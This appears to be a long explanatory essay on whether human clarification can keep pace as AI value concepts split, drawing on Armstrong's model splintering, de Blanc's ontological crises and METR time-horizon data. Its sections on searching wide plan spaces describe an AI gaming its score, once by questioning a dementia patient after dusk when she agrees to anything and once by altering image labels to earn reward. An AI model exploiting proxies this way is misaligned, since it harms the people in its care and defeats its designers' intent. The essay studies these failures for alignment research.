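# Query burden: whether human clarification can keep up as value concepts split

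## How a value concept splits and why an AI system would ask

People usually give an AI system its goals in ordinary words such as "wellbeing", "consent" or "a patient's wishes". Each of these expresses a value concept, a concept people use to state a goal or a moral standard. A value concept rests on features of the world that normally occur together, and when some occur without the others, the concept may no longer support a single verdict. One proposal from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on human values, is that the system should then ask people what they mean. Answering takes time and judgment, both of which are limited. Query burden is the problem of whether people can answer as many questions as the system needs to ask.

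Suppose an AI system manages the long-term care of a woman with dementia. It schedules her medication, books her appointments and briefs the nurses, and her family has told it to respect her wishes. For years this instruction causes no difficulty, because four signs of what she wants agree: what she says now, what she wrote while she could still decide for herself, what she would say if she were well informed, and how she behaves. For example, she says she dislikes her sedative, and her written statement asks for as little sedation as possible. A full account of the drug's effects would give her no reason to change her mind, and she pushes away the cup it comes in. The system could follow any of the four signs and serve her equally well.

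Then a new treatment arrives, a monthly hospital infusion that restores part of the lost memory for a year or two. (The drug is invented, but the kind of conflict is real.) Eight years ago she signed a refusal of all hospital treatment except pain relief, to take effect once she could no longer recognise her children. She has reached that point. On most days she says yes when a nurse describes the infusion, but during a trial session she pulls at the line and cries to go home. She might accept it if she were well informed, since she wrote the refusal believing that nothing could bring the memory back. Her present words, and perhaps her informed judgment, are reasons to give the infusion, while her signed refusal and her behaviour are reasons not to. An instruction to "respect her wishes" is therefore no longer enough to decide whether to give it.

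The law already deals with similar problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes one orthodox legal standard, substituted judgment, under which a surrogate reconstructs what the patient would have wanted in the current circumstances if she could decide. An advance directive helps the surrogate do this. But under the law of England and Wales, an advance refusal becomes invalid if the patient has acted in a way clearly inconsistent with it, according to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005). The refusal is also inapplicable if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she did not anticipate circumstances that now exist and that they would have affected her decision, which comes close to describing the infusion.

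It is harder to decide how much weight a patient's present statements should carry. In one English case, the judge accepted that a patient's recent and fleeting statements that she would take treatment would not by themselves have undone an otherwise valid refusal. 39 Essex Chambers' *Re QQ*, a commentary on the judgment, adds that the judge left open whether sustained statements might do so, even from someone who had lost the capacity to decide. Together these rules give every sign some weight, but they don't rank the signs in a way that a care system could look up.

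### Models, refinements and refactorings

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining Aligned AI, calls this kind of event model splintering. He holds that most descriptive labels stand for bundles of correlated features. A concept splits when those features no longer correlate, either because the world has changed or because the agent has come to understand it in more detail. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), he said that such changes lie on a continuum. At one end, someone paints a car a new colour and it is obviously still a car. At the other, the basic categories of the agent's world-model change, and it may be quite unclear what should become of the old concept.

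His formal version starts with a model, written M = {F, E, Q}.

- F is a set of features, such as the colour of an object or the temperature of a gas.
- E is the set of environments for which the model is valid, each of them a combination of feature values.
- Q is a probability distribution that lets the agent infer some features from others. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the environment belongs to the group E₁, given that it belongs to the group E₂.

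For the care system before the infusion, F includes the four signs, E contains the ordinary situations of a nursing home, and Q makes it nearly certain that the signs agree.

A new model M′ = {F′, E′, Q′} is a refinement of M if it covers everything that M covers and does at least as well there, by some standard such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong defines coverage with a map q from the new model's environments to the old model's, which typically works by dropping the extra features. Every old environment must have at least one new environment that maps to it, but some new environments may have no counterpart in the old model.

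Now suppose that the agent has a reward function R, a rule that gives each old environment a score for how good it is. A refactoring of R is a reward function R′ on the new model that reproduces the old scores wherever there were any:

R′(e′) = R(q(e′)), for every new environment e′ that q maps back to an old one.

This condition does not constrain the scores in environments that the old model did not cover, so two refactorings that match on everything the agent has seen can differ completely on what it sees next.

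Armstrong studies the step from one imperfect model to another, instead of starting from an ideal reasoner that holds every possible hypothesis from the beginning. He does this because an agent that is supposed to ask for help needs some sign that the moment is unusual. An ideal reasoner would have no such sign in its calculation, since it would get through a scientific revolution by moving probability from some hypotheses to others, as it does with every observation.

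### Red cubes and blue eggs

He works through the idea using two kinds of object borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Rubes" are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, and "bleggs" are furry blue eggs that glow. In his example, the agent's first model contains only colour and texture, and the agent's reward is the number of red objects.

The agent then refines its model by adding shape and glow. Many reward functions now fit the old scores. The agent could count red things, smooth things, cubes or dark things, or it could use any weighted mixture

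R′ = a·(red) + b·(smooth) + c·(cube) + d·(dark), with a + b + c + d = 1.

Every rube has all four properties and scores 1, while every blegg has none and scores 0. All of the infinitely many refactorings agree on these scores, so the new features have caused no split and the agent has nothing to ask. This is true even if some of the weights are absurd. One of Armstrong's examples gives cubes a weight of 1, smoothness and darkness a half each, and redness minus 1. The agent then values colour the wrong way round, but its total for any collection of ordinary rubes and bleggs is still correct. Blurred colours also cause no split. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, the agent can group the shades under the old labels, because colour still matches the other properties.

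If one red, furry, dark cube is added to a world of a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, counting red objects gives it a score of 1 and counting smooth objects gives it 0. The general mixture gives it a + c + d, or 1 − b, so its score depends only on b, the weight of smoothness. The agent could not have learned that weight from any number of ordinary rubes and bleggs. The infusion poses the same problem, because years of agreement about sedatives and mealtimes contain no information about how to weigh the patient's signature against what she says now.

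This definition is too broad, though. "Count the red objects, except for this one" is also a refactoring of the original reward, even when the excluded object is an ordinary rube, so every new object would split the reward, as would every further second of time. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, roughly those that the agent can express simply in terms of its features. A refinement splinters the reward when it leaves no single natural refactoring. In the cases that matter here, it leaves several that disagree, and each is a candidate extension of the concept, one way of applying it to the new situation.

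Filan raised the same difficulty with Armstrong, using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that grows almost every day. For any concept, one can imagine an extension that reverses its meaning when the next block is added. Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter constantly and that the space of possible extensions is huge and growing. But he denied that the space of useful and acceptable extensions grows with it, because people would reject a reversal for no reason if asked, and nothing else in human values behaves that way.

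That is a reasonable reply to the blockchain example, but it is less reassuring about exceptions that have a reason. Suppose the factory that sorts rubes and bleggs keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. The correct rule for the sorting robot is then "sort all of them except these two", which looks just like the gerrymandered rules that the naturalness condition excludes. Armstrong also concedes that his definition relies on loose terms, since it doesn't specify how simple is simple enough or how far apart two extensions must be to count as disagreeing. He would rather speak of degrees of splintering. This matters for query burden because the number of splits a system finds depends partly on where its designers set those thresholds. If the
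 settings are too sensitive, the care system will ask about trivial matters, and if they aren't sensitive enough, it will treat the infusion as just another appointment.

The order in which an agent learns also matters. Suppose the care system at first models only what the patient says, and fully adopts the goal "do what she says now" before it takes account of her document or her behaviour. When those features are added, the goal still applies without trouble, because what she says now is still well defined. Yet the early cases the system learned from fitted all four signs equally. Armstrong's remedy is for the agent to test each new model against the original training cases rather than against its latest reading of them. Otherwise, a series of seemingly harmless steps can commit the agent to one sign without anyone having chosen it.

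### Asking at the split

*Reward splintering for AI design* shows that an AI system doesn't always need to ask a question when it learns a new feature. In its example, users click "happy" or "disappointed" after each interaction with the system, and a click on "happy" earns the reward. If the system starts to model the user's mood before the interaction, it predicts clicks better and its goal stays the same. If it starts to model smiles, it finds that they explain the past rewards almost as well as clicks do. The rewarded feature has now split into clicks and smiles, but the reward hasn't split, because whatever produces smiles also produces clicks. The reward splits only when the system meets users who smile and leave before the survey, or bored users who click at random. Likewise, the patient's signature and her spoken words were always separate, but for years no one needed to choose between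 them.

The essay also offers a measure. Let r stand for a candidate reward function. Each candidate gets a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d is the distance between r and the scores that people have already supplied, and c is the complexity of r. Simple candidates with a close fit weigh the most. Let m(r) be the highest expected score, as r counts it, that any course of action can achieve. The system then calculates

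Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r).

The system compares how well it would do by tailoring its actions to each candidate separately with how well it would do by choosing a single course of action for the weighted mixture. If one course of action is best under every candidate, the difference is zero. For the infusion, suppose there are two candidates, each with a weight of one half. One gives treatment a score of 1 and no treatment 0, and the other reverses the scores. Tailored action would score 1 under either candidate, while either single choice would score one half on average, so the difference is one half. When the difference passes a set threshold, the system concludes that its reward has split.

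At that point, Armstrong would have the system ask people. Human feedback is slower and more expensive than almost everything else in a learning system, so it makes sense to save it for places where the reward splinters and several options remain open. A query is a request for a person to say which extension is meant, or what to do in a case where the extensions conflict. The care system could ask the patient's daughter whether the refusal was supposed to cover treatments that nobody could then foresee, or whether to go ahead with the infusion on Tuesday. The question about Tuesday may be easier to answer, but the answer would give the system much less information about what to do next month.

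*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests choosing the question that best distinguishes between candidates that fit the evidence well and are hard to satisfy together. Asking the daughter whether her mother likes to be comfortable would be useless, since every candidate already implies that she does. Armstrong remarks that a more rigorous treatment would also consider the value of information, meaning how much having the answer before acting is likely to improve the system's best decision, and the future splits the system expects. Those splits could change the choice of question quite a lot. If three more memory treatments are in development, it is worth finding out why she signed the refusal, even if a plain yes or no would settle the present case faster.

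Researchers in active inverse reinforcement learning had already designed agents that choose informative questions. Those agents treat the reward function as unknown and people as a source of information about it. Armstrong sees his own approach more as one in which the reward is known but the features that define it are uncertain or may later splinter. An agent whose features keep splitting has no obvious point at which it can stop asking, whereas one with a fixed list of possible rewards can hope to reach the end of its questions.

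Asking also works only if the right extension is among the candidates. A care system that considers only "what she says" and "what she wrote", and not what she would say if well informed, will ask the daughter a clear question that leaves out the option the daughter would have chosen. Armstrong told Filan that finding good candidates is one of the bigger challenges, perhaps bigger than choosing among them, and that people misread him in thinking he relies on human feedback to choose. He called asking a "practical stopgap for current systems" and said it would ultimately not work. He mentioned alternatives, including an idealised form of human feedback and a cautious compromise between the candidates. He did not say when the stopgap would fail, but that must depend in part on how many questions there are.

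### Which splits call for an answer

The proposal does not require a human ruling on every split in every concept. If it did, it would fail at once. Rebecca Gorman and Armstrong use "model splintering" for the breakdown of any feature or concept in the move from one world-model to another, and "concept extrapolation" for the work of extending the concept across the gap. When the concept is a value, a preference, a goal or a reward function, they use the terms "value splintering" and "value extrapolation". Only these cases call for a judgment about what people want. A care system may also have to revise its notion of how a drug reaches the brain, but it can do so by checking predictions against results, without asking the family.

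Mistakes about value concepts also do more harm than mistakes about descriptive ones. *Reward splintering for AI design* asks whether people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, are truly happy. The answer matters little to someone who only wants to describe the world, and a second word for their condition would do no harm. But if an AI system's goal is to increase happiness, deciding that these people lack "true happiness" removes their happiness from the goal, and the system may then sacrifice it freely to other ends. The woman in the care example is in a similar position.

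The two sorts of concept are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because values refer to facts. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the stopping of the heart, since permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. "Death" sounds like a medical term, but the law of homicide and many advance refusals depend on it. In the care example, the patient's refusal takes effect when she can no longer recognise her children. If the infusion lets her recognise them on some mornings and not on others, then "recognise" has split, and a word that looked purely factual has led to a dispute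 about her wishes. Leaving out concepts on which no value depends reduces the number of queries, but by less than a quick sorting into facts and values would suggest.

Whether asking can work then depends on two rates. The first is how fast the system needs answers, which depends on how often value concepts split and how many of those splits earlier answers already settle. The second is how fast people can answer well, with enough understanding of the case and before the system has to act. Query burden is the number of queries needed in a given period relative to the number people can answer well in that time. Suppose, for illustration, that the care system looks after 400 patients, that each produces one unsettled split a month, and that a physician needs half an hour for each query. The queries would take 200 hours a month, which exceeds what one full-time physician can give. If every answer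 also settled three similar cases, they would take only 50 hours, which would be quite practical. If each patient instead produced a split every week and no answer settled other cases, they would take well over 800 hours a month. When queries keep arriving faster than people can answer them, the backlog keeps growing, and the patients in it still need care while they wait.

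## Three things that multiply the splits

The family in the care example had only one split to resolve, and they could take a week to talk it over. A backlog builds up only if splits keep coming. They will come faster if the system changes the basic categories it uses to describe the world, if it searches far more plans than any person could think of, or if it works for a long time without supervision.

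### New categories

An ontology shift is a change in the basic categories of an agent's model of the world, such as the change from Newtonian to relativistic physics. Such a shift can unsettle every concept that relied on the old categories, even before any odd case turns up, whereas the infusion strained one concept in one case.

Total rest mass, one of Armstrong's examples, shows how a single concept can split. In Newtonian physics, the mass of a thing is the sum of the masses of its parts, and nothing that happens inside a sealed vessel changes the total. In relativity, the sum can change while the mass of the whole stays the same. If an electron in the vessel meets a positron, its antimatter counterpart, both vanish and leave light, whose particles have no rest mass. The sum over those parts drops to zero, but the vessel weighs what it did before because the energy of the trapped light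 counts towards the mass of the whole. A machine told to "keep the total mass constant" has failed if that means the sum of the parts' masses, but succeeded if it means the mass of the whole.

Physics can make this look easier than it is. Armstrong told Filan that its concepts usually have one clear successor, though perhaps only because physicists discarded the others. Temperature has two successors. One is the physicist's quantity, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements it could be in). The other is felt heat, which belongs to neuroscience. On a winter morning, a steel railing and a wooden bench have the same physical temperature, but the railing feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. People can use the first concept to predict when water boils and the second to decide whether to wear gloves. But if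 an old woman shivers in a room at 24 degrees, a care system that has to keep her warm must choose between them.

"Her wishes" could go the same way on a larger scale. Suppose the care system replaces its everyday picture of the patient, as a person who has wishes and states them, with a much more accurate model of her brain. The new model predicts from minute to minute what she will say and do, using short-lived tendencies that compete with each other. Some lead to speech and others to movement, and the balance shifts with sleep and pain. Nothing in the model corresponds to a wish. She still shows the four signs from the last section, such as saying yes and pulling at the line, but the model contains no single thing for them to be signs of. This one improvement in prediction unsettles four value concepts, because "consent", "refusal" and "distress" need a new basis too. The nurses understood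 all of them in terms of a person with one mind about the matter.

Armstrong's example of a category that many standards depend on is "human". He argued to Filan that fundamental human rights have been fairly easy to extend in the modern world because the line between humans and everything else is fairly clear. Some of the biggest fights are about embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with different abilities and perhaps no interest in some things that other people value, the same difficulty would have affected the whole list of rights.

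Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed an early method for translating such an agent's goal into its new model. In his starting example, an agent must hold a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms, so it cannot score any state until it has translated its goal. The designers could instead define the goal by the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because an input is only a proxy for the changes the designers want, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

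He proposes a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over the old states. If U is the old goal, the new goal is U∘φ, so a new state gets the average score of the old states it maps to. To find φ, he adds a second map from the old model to the new one and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. A search program then adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, as small as it can.

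His test case is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends to the old ends, and the new second and fourth positions to the old second and third. It split the new middle position about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a score of 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else, and almost anyone would have translated it the same way.

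No one had to answer a question to get that result. If the method worked in general, ontology shifts would add little to query burden. But de Blanc calls it ad hoc, defines it only for one class of simple models, and says it is not computationally tractable for large ones. Even with unlimited computing power, φ would depend only on how states behave and what the agent observes. Suppose the care system's old model had one state called "calm", with a high score, and the new model distinguishes a patient who is content from one who is too sedated to protest. Both have a steady pulse and neither shouts, so the map may well send both to "calm" and give them the same score. A refactoring in Armstrong's sense leaves the scores of unfamiliar environments open, which prompts the system to ask. De Blanc's map gives every new state a score, so an agent that relied on it would have no reason to ask anyone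 about sedation.

### Plans nobody would have thought of

New abilities can also split a system's concepts, even when its basic categories stay the same. Armstrong described a toy case to Filan in which an AI earns its reward from labelled images. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". If the AI then becomes able to change the writing, it can produce an unsmiling face with the word "happy" on it, and the training images don't settle whether that should earn the reward.

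Most of the things a system newly becomes able to do will be harmless or pointless, but a system that searches for high scores can find the rare harmful ones. Suppose the designers of the care system score its weekly timetables by how often the patient agrees to her care. Ordinary timetables differ in how long the nurses spend explaining things and how many choices they offer her. Under all of them, her agreement is a good guide to what she wants, and their scores are limited because she doesn't want everything. A few possible timetables avoid this limit by putting every question to her after dusk, when she is tired and confused and says yes to anything. Hardly any random timetable would look like this, but a system that compares a million of them will find one and rank it first.

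Invented numbers can illustrate how strong the effect can be. Suppose one plan in 10,000 splits the concept, and one in ten of those scores higher than every ordinary plan. Then one plan in 100,000 will win if the system considers it.

- A system that compares 100 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of considering such a plan.
- One that compares 100,000 has a 63% chance.
- One that compares a million has a 99.995% chance.

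The available plans are the same in all three cases. The split is rare among them but appears in nearly every plan the strongest system chooses.

Simpler goals show the same pattern. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that once a proxy becomes the core objective, people and AI agents tend to maximise it in place of the value it stood for. King Midas wanted gold and lost the people he loved. The essay traces the problem to the many unstated constraints that any simple measure of value leaves out. Adding one missing constraint therefore only partly solves the problem. If the designers forbid questions after dusk, the search continues over the remaining timetables, and the next one selected may exploit something else they left out, such as her habit of agreeing with one nurse.

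The argument applies only when a system searches widely and some odd plans can satisfy its score easily. A system that only rearranges timetables the nurses have used before will seldom find such a plan, though it will also miss many good ones. A plan may also be unusual because it is better. No one could have offered the patient the infusion eight years earlier, and it might be the best thing that could happen to her. So the system has to find out which unfamiliar plans are bad rather than refuse them all, and some of the bad ones will look good because they mislead the person judging them.

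### Ten thousand steps

Long operation multiplies splits. If each step has probability p of bringing a value-relevant split, then T steps bring pT splits on average. With p = 0.001 and T = 10,000, that is 10 splits. If the steps are independent, the chance of having no splits at all is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005.

If the care system makes 25 small decisions a day for each of its 400 patients, it takes ten thousand steps daily. Ten splits a day come to about 300 a month, and at half an hour each, answering them would take about 150 hours of a physician's time.

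The value of p here is purely illustrative, and it is unlikely to stay constant. It may fall as the system gains experience, since a care home is a repetitive place and each answer may cover later cases. It may also rise. The system moves further from the situations in which people taught it, partly through its own doing. After it has reorganised the staffing, the drug rounds and the visiting hours, its instructions apply to a home that no one had in mind when they wrote them. Splits may also arrive in clusters, as they would after an ontology shift. These differences matter more than the starting value:

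| How the splits arrive | Expected splits in 10,000 steps | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| p stays at 0.001 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| p starts at 0.001 and halves every 1,000 steps | about 2 | 0.14 |
| p starts at 0.001 and doubles every 1,000 steps | about 1,000 | practically zero |
| Each step has a 0.0001 chance of a burst of ten splits | 10 | 0.37 |

The first and last rows have the same average but would feel quite different to the people who answer. In the last row, more than a third of runs produce no questions, and the others produce at least ten at once.

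How large T can become depends on how long AI agents can work unaided, which is hard to measure. The best-known figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR. It gives each model a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The time horizon measures difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. METR also notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

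In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May the strongest models had exceeded the range the test could measure reliably, and METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and describes abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

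Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Tasks must be much shorter for agents to complete them 80% of the time. For that standard, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a benchmark-based projection of 26.7 hours for the start of September with internal data from OpenAI and Google. His ratios imply task lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

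Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a striking recent figure for elapsed time. During testing, the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it out so that a computer can check every step.

That run involved a huge number of steps and hardly any value concepts, so its p was close to zero. This is probably typical of the longest runs, because agents have improved fastest where a machine can check the result. They do worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what an old refusal was meant to cover looks more like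 those tasks than like checking a proof.

T can be large even where values matter. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the care system's day is likewise made up of many short tasks. The system might manage only ten-minute tasks reliably and still do 10,000 of them between human reviews. For work of this kind, T depends more on how often a human reviews it than on what the model can do.

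### Can any new fact split any concept?

Filan's blockchain example casts doubt on the calculation's assumption that most steps bring no value-relevant split. Armstrong first answered that few of the conceivable extensions are acceptable, and the two then argued about how a system could identify the acceptable ones.

Filan compared the blockchain case with one in which someone switches off everybody's consciousness. Both changes give the world a feature that was absent from the old data. The blockchain change is irrelevant to almost everything people value, while switching off consciousness destroys nearly all of it, but a system that can detect only that something is new can't tell them apart. In a sharper version of the problem, Filan has always wanted a high bank balance. The system could extend that preference to mean that he still wants it high tomorrow, or that he wants it high until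 the blockchain reaches a certain length and low after that. Past that length the two extensions have nothing in common, so the system can't find a compromise that respects both.

Armstrong asked what evidence supported the second extension. People who plan to cash out on a certain date, or who have come to think that money is evil, show it in what they say and do. Without such evidence, the system should ignore the reversal, just as scientists ignore similar reversals in ordinary induction. The standard example is "grue", an invented colour that means green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald so far has been grue, but no one expects emeralds to be blue after that date. He added that hardly anyone cares about blockchains for their own sake. The system has to learn what people want their money for, which is a question about values, but after that the link between the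 blockchain and the account is a matter of fact.

Armstrong also suggested that the strange extensions might cancel out, because for every one that reverses a value at the next block, another doubles it, and there is no reason to prefer either. Filan objected that a value and its own reversal average zero, so the system might stop caring about anything. Including the doubling only partly fixes this. If a value has a strength of 1 under the ordinary extension, the reversal (−1) and the doubling (+2) average one half, and only a tripling would bring the average back to 1. Averaging is therefore safe only if the ordinary extension starts with much more weight than the strange ones. Armstrong compared this to the problem of induction, and said that the extra weight could come from simplicity and from the absence of such reversals elsewhere in human values.

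His broadest reply is an analogy with physics. Each atom added to a room multiplies the number of possible arrangements, and physicists cope by grouping arrangements and using statistics. He saw no reason this wouldn't work for values too. It works for gases because a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, predict everything an engineer wants to know, as experiments confirm. Values have no agreed list of such quantities. A summary recording that the patient says yes on seven days out of ten would omit the one detail that matters if the other three are the days when her mind is clearest.

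The best evidence that the candidates can stay few without constant human help comes from an experiment with images. Each training image showed a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower, but a classifier could find hundreds, since it could sort the images by any single curve of either digit. Armstrong reported that unlabelled images narrow the choice. If they include many with a zero above a one, the upper and lower digits no longer always match, and they become the two candidates worth considering. If they include digits with mismatched left and right halves, other candidates emerge. So a system can learn from unlabelled data which features vary separately, and it can disregard other features until the data separates them too.

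This takes care of features that never vary separately from the others, but it doesn't show which separations matter. For that, the replies depend on human judgment. Armstrong acknowledged this, saying that "human judgment is very clear as to what is irrelevant" in examples like the blockchain. When Filan asked how to put that judgment into code, Armstrong suggested scoring each extension on several criteria at once, including its simplicity, whether it reverses at random, and how well it fits people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences, including how to extend them to new cases). He also conceded that programmers build in values without noticing. Someone who writes a filter that treats every list article as clickbait has made a judgment about what is good for readers, although the code only checks for lists.

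A filter for relevance would contain many judgments of this kind, and some would be wrong. Many people with dementia become more confused towards evening, so the hour is what makes the timetable that puts every question after dusk a problem. A designer might reasonably miss this and tell the care system that wishes don't depend on clocks, treating the hour of the day like the blockchain. Armstrong's rule allows for such exceptions, because he would take a reversal seriously if there were hints of one, and her confusion is a hint. But the system can recognise the hint only if it has already learned that confusion weakens a yes, which is part of what "consent" means. Otherwise it has to ask. That may take little effort, since one answer could cover every patient in the home, but it is still a query, and someone has to realise that it needs asking.

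Judgments of relevance also change. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension is the move from the American declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He thinks the second follows fairly directly from the first, even though it conflicts with the declaration's original intent. Many people in 1776 would have said that a person's sex was obviously relevant to the right to vote. If a machine had asked them which features it could ignore, they would have wrongly told it that sex was not one of them.

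Armstrong's replies remove features that don't matter, so the blockchain does not make every moment a crisis. But the number of possible conflicts also grows among the features that do matter, and those conflicts are harder to deal with. Four yes-or-no signs of a patient's wishes can form 16 patterns, and the signs disagree in 14 of them. With five signs there are 30 patterns of disagreement, and with twenty there are more than a million. Most of these will never occur in an ordinary nursing home, because the signs are strongly correlated there. A system that searches for extreme plans, or that has just replaced its categories, has much less reason to count on those correlations.

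## How many answers the splits require

Suppose k yes-or-no features have always agreed in the past. There are 2^k − 2 mixed cases in which they disagree, which makes 14 for k = 4 and 1,022 for k = 10. If the right verdict in one mixed case has no bearing on the right verdict in any other, the care system has to ask about each case separately. Otherwise, it may need fewer questions.

Suppose that exactly one sign decides the matter and the system has to find out which. It can describe to the daughter a patient whose present words and signed statement favour treatment, while the patient's informed judgment and behaviour count against it. If the daughter would treat this patient, the deciding sign is either the words or the statement, and one more question separates them. Each answer halves the list of candidates, so for k signs the system needs log₂ k questions, rounded up, which is 2 for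 four signs and 4 for ten.

Real rules probably lie somewhere in between. The daughter may think that certain signs each carry a veto, so that treatment requires a yes on all of them. The system can find the vetoes with one question per sign, asking about a case where that sign is a no and the rest are a yes. If she would still treat the patient, that sign has no veto.

A weaker assumption is that an extra sign in favour of treatment never counts against it, but this may save few questions. If the daughter's rule is to treat when at least three of the four signs are in favour, the system has to ask about all six cases with two signs in favour and all four cases with three. If it skipped any of them, the opposite verdict in that case would still fit everything it knew. It therefore needs 10 of the 14 possible questions. With ten signs and a rule that requires at least six, it needs 462 questions.

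| What the system knows in advance | Questions for 4 signs | Questions for 10 signs |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one sign decides | 2 | 4 |
| Some of the signs carry a veto | 4 | 10 |
| An extra sign in favour never counts against treatment | at least 10 | at least 462 |
| Nothing | 14 | 1,022 |

These are worst cases for a system that must learn the whole rule. A system that waits for cases to arise can ignore patterns that never occur. Even so, the burden depends less on how many mixed cases exist than on how much an answer about one reveals about the others.

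### Choosing among a few candidates

A system needs a list of candidates before it can halve it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) shows how an image classifier can produce one. The paper addresses problems such as a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung also have the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can score well on these images by detecting the drain, but it will then do badly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

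Lee and colleagues train one network with several outputs, called heads, which must all label the training images correctly. The heads also receive unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used, and the training pushes their predictions on these images towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's prediction does not help predict another's. Training the heads only to disagree would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still be using the same feature. The system then ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, a person labels the top few, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right.

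Very few labels can be enough. The researchers altered two standard image collections so that a misleading feature, such as the background behind a bird, matched the correct label in every training image. With 4 labels from the new setting, their method beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or a truck, and a single well-chosen label identified the better classifier. So few labels are enough because the person is only choosing between finished classifiers.

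The list of classifiers has to be good, though. When the researchers trained two classifiers without pushing them towards independence, both tended to rely on the same features. Choosing between them gave 36.0% accuracy on the hardest group of altered bird images, compared with 82.4% for the new method. But on an unaltered collection of celebrity photographs, the new method reached only 55.0% on the hardest group, while a competing method reached 81.1% when its designers could tune it with labels for the misleading feature.

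Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a benchmark around the same task, using the smiling faces and written words of his toy example. As he explained to Filan, the system has to detect that the two features no longer match and produce a candidate for each. A person then labels one conflicting image to show which candidate was meant. The benchmark varies the share of conflicting images among the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues' method works best when about half of the unlabelled images conflict, while Aligned AI's method reached 92.5% accuracy when only one in ten did. A later version, called ACE, needed one bit of human feedback to learn to tell smiles from frowns, even though every training image also carried a coloured bar that was much easier to detect.

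Much of the saving comes from the unlabelled images. If a classifier for Armstrong's paired digits had 256 curves to choose from and only one was right, a person would have to answer eight questions, each ruling out half of the remaining curves. Once the unlabelled images have narrowed the choice to the upper and the lower digit, one question is enough.

These were small image classifiers, and current AI systems can list several readings of an instruction in plain English without special training. The dependence on unlabelled examples is harder to avoid. The care system has no past infusions in which signature and speech diverged in various ways. It has one patient, and the conflict is new. It can imagine further cases, but it then has to rely on its own idea of which features could diverge.

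### When a wrong guess is permanent

The care system cannot give a patient the infusion to find out whether she would have refused it, whereas a classifier can make mistakes while it learns without harming anyone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how many questions an agent needs to ask when it cannot learn by trial and error in this way. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a war.

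In their model, the agent works for T steps. At step t it meets a situation xₜ and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do there. Each action has a payoff μₜ between 0 and 1, the chance of getting through the step without a catastrophe, provided none has happened already. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of all the payoffs, so small risks add up. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per step leaves about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps, but less than 0.005% over a million.

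The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor. The mentor follows a fixed policy π, a rule that gives one action for each situation. Plaut and colleagues compare the two with a quantity called regret:

regret = (the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (the agent's chance).

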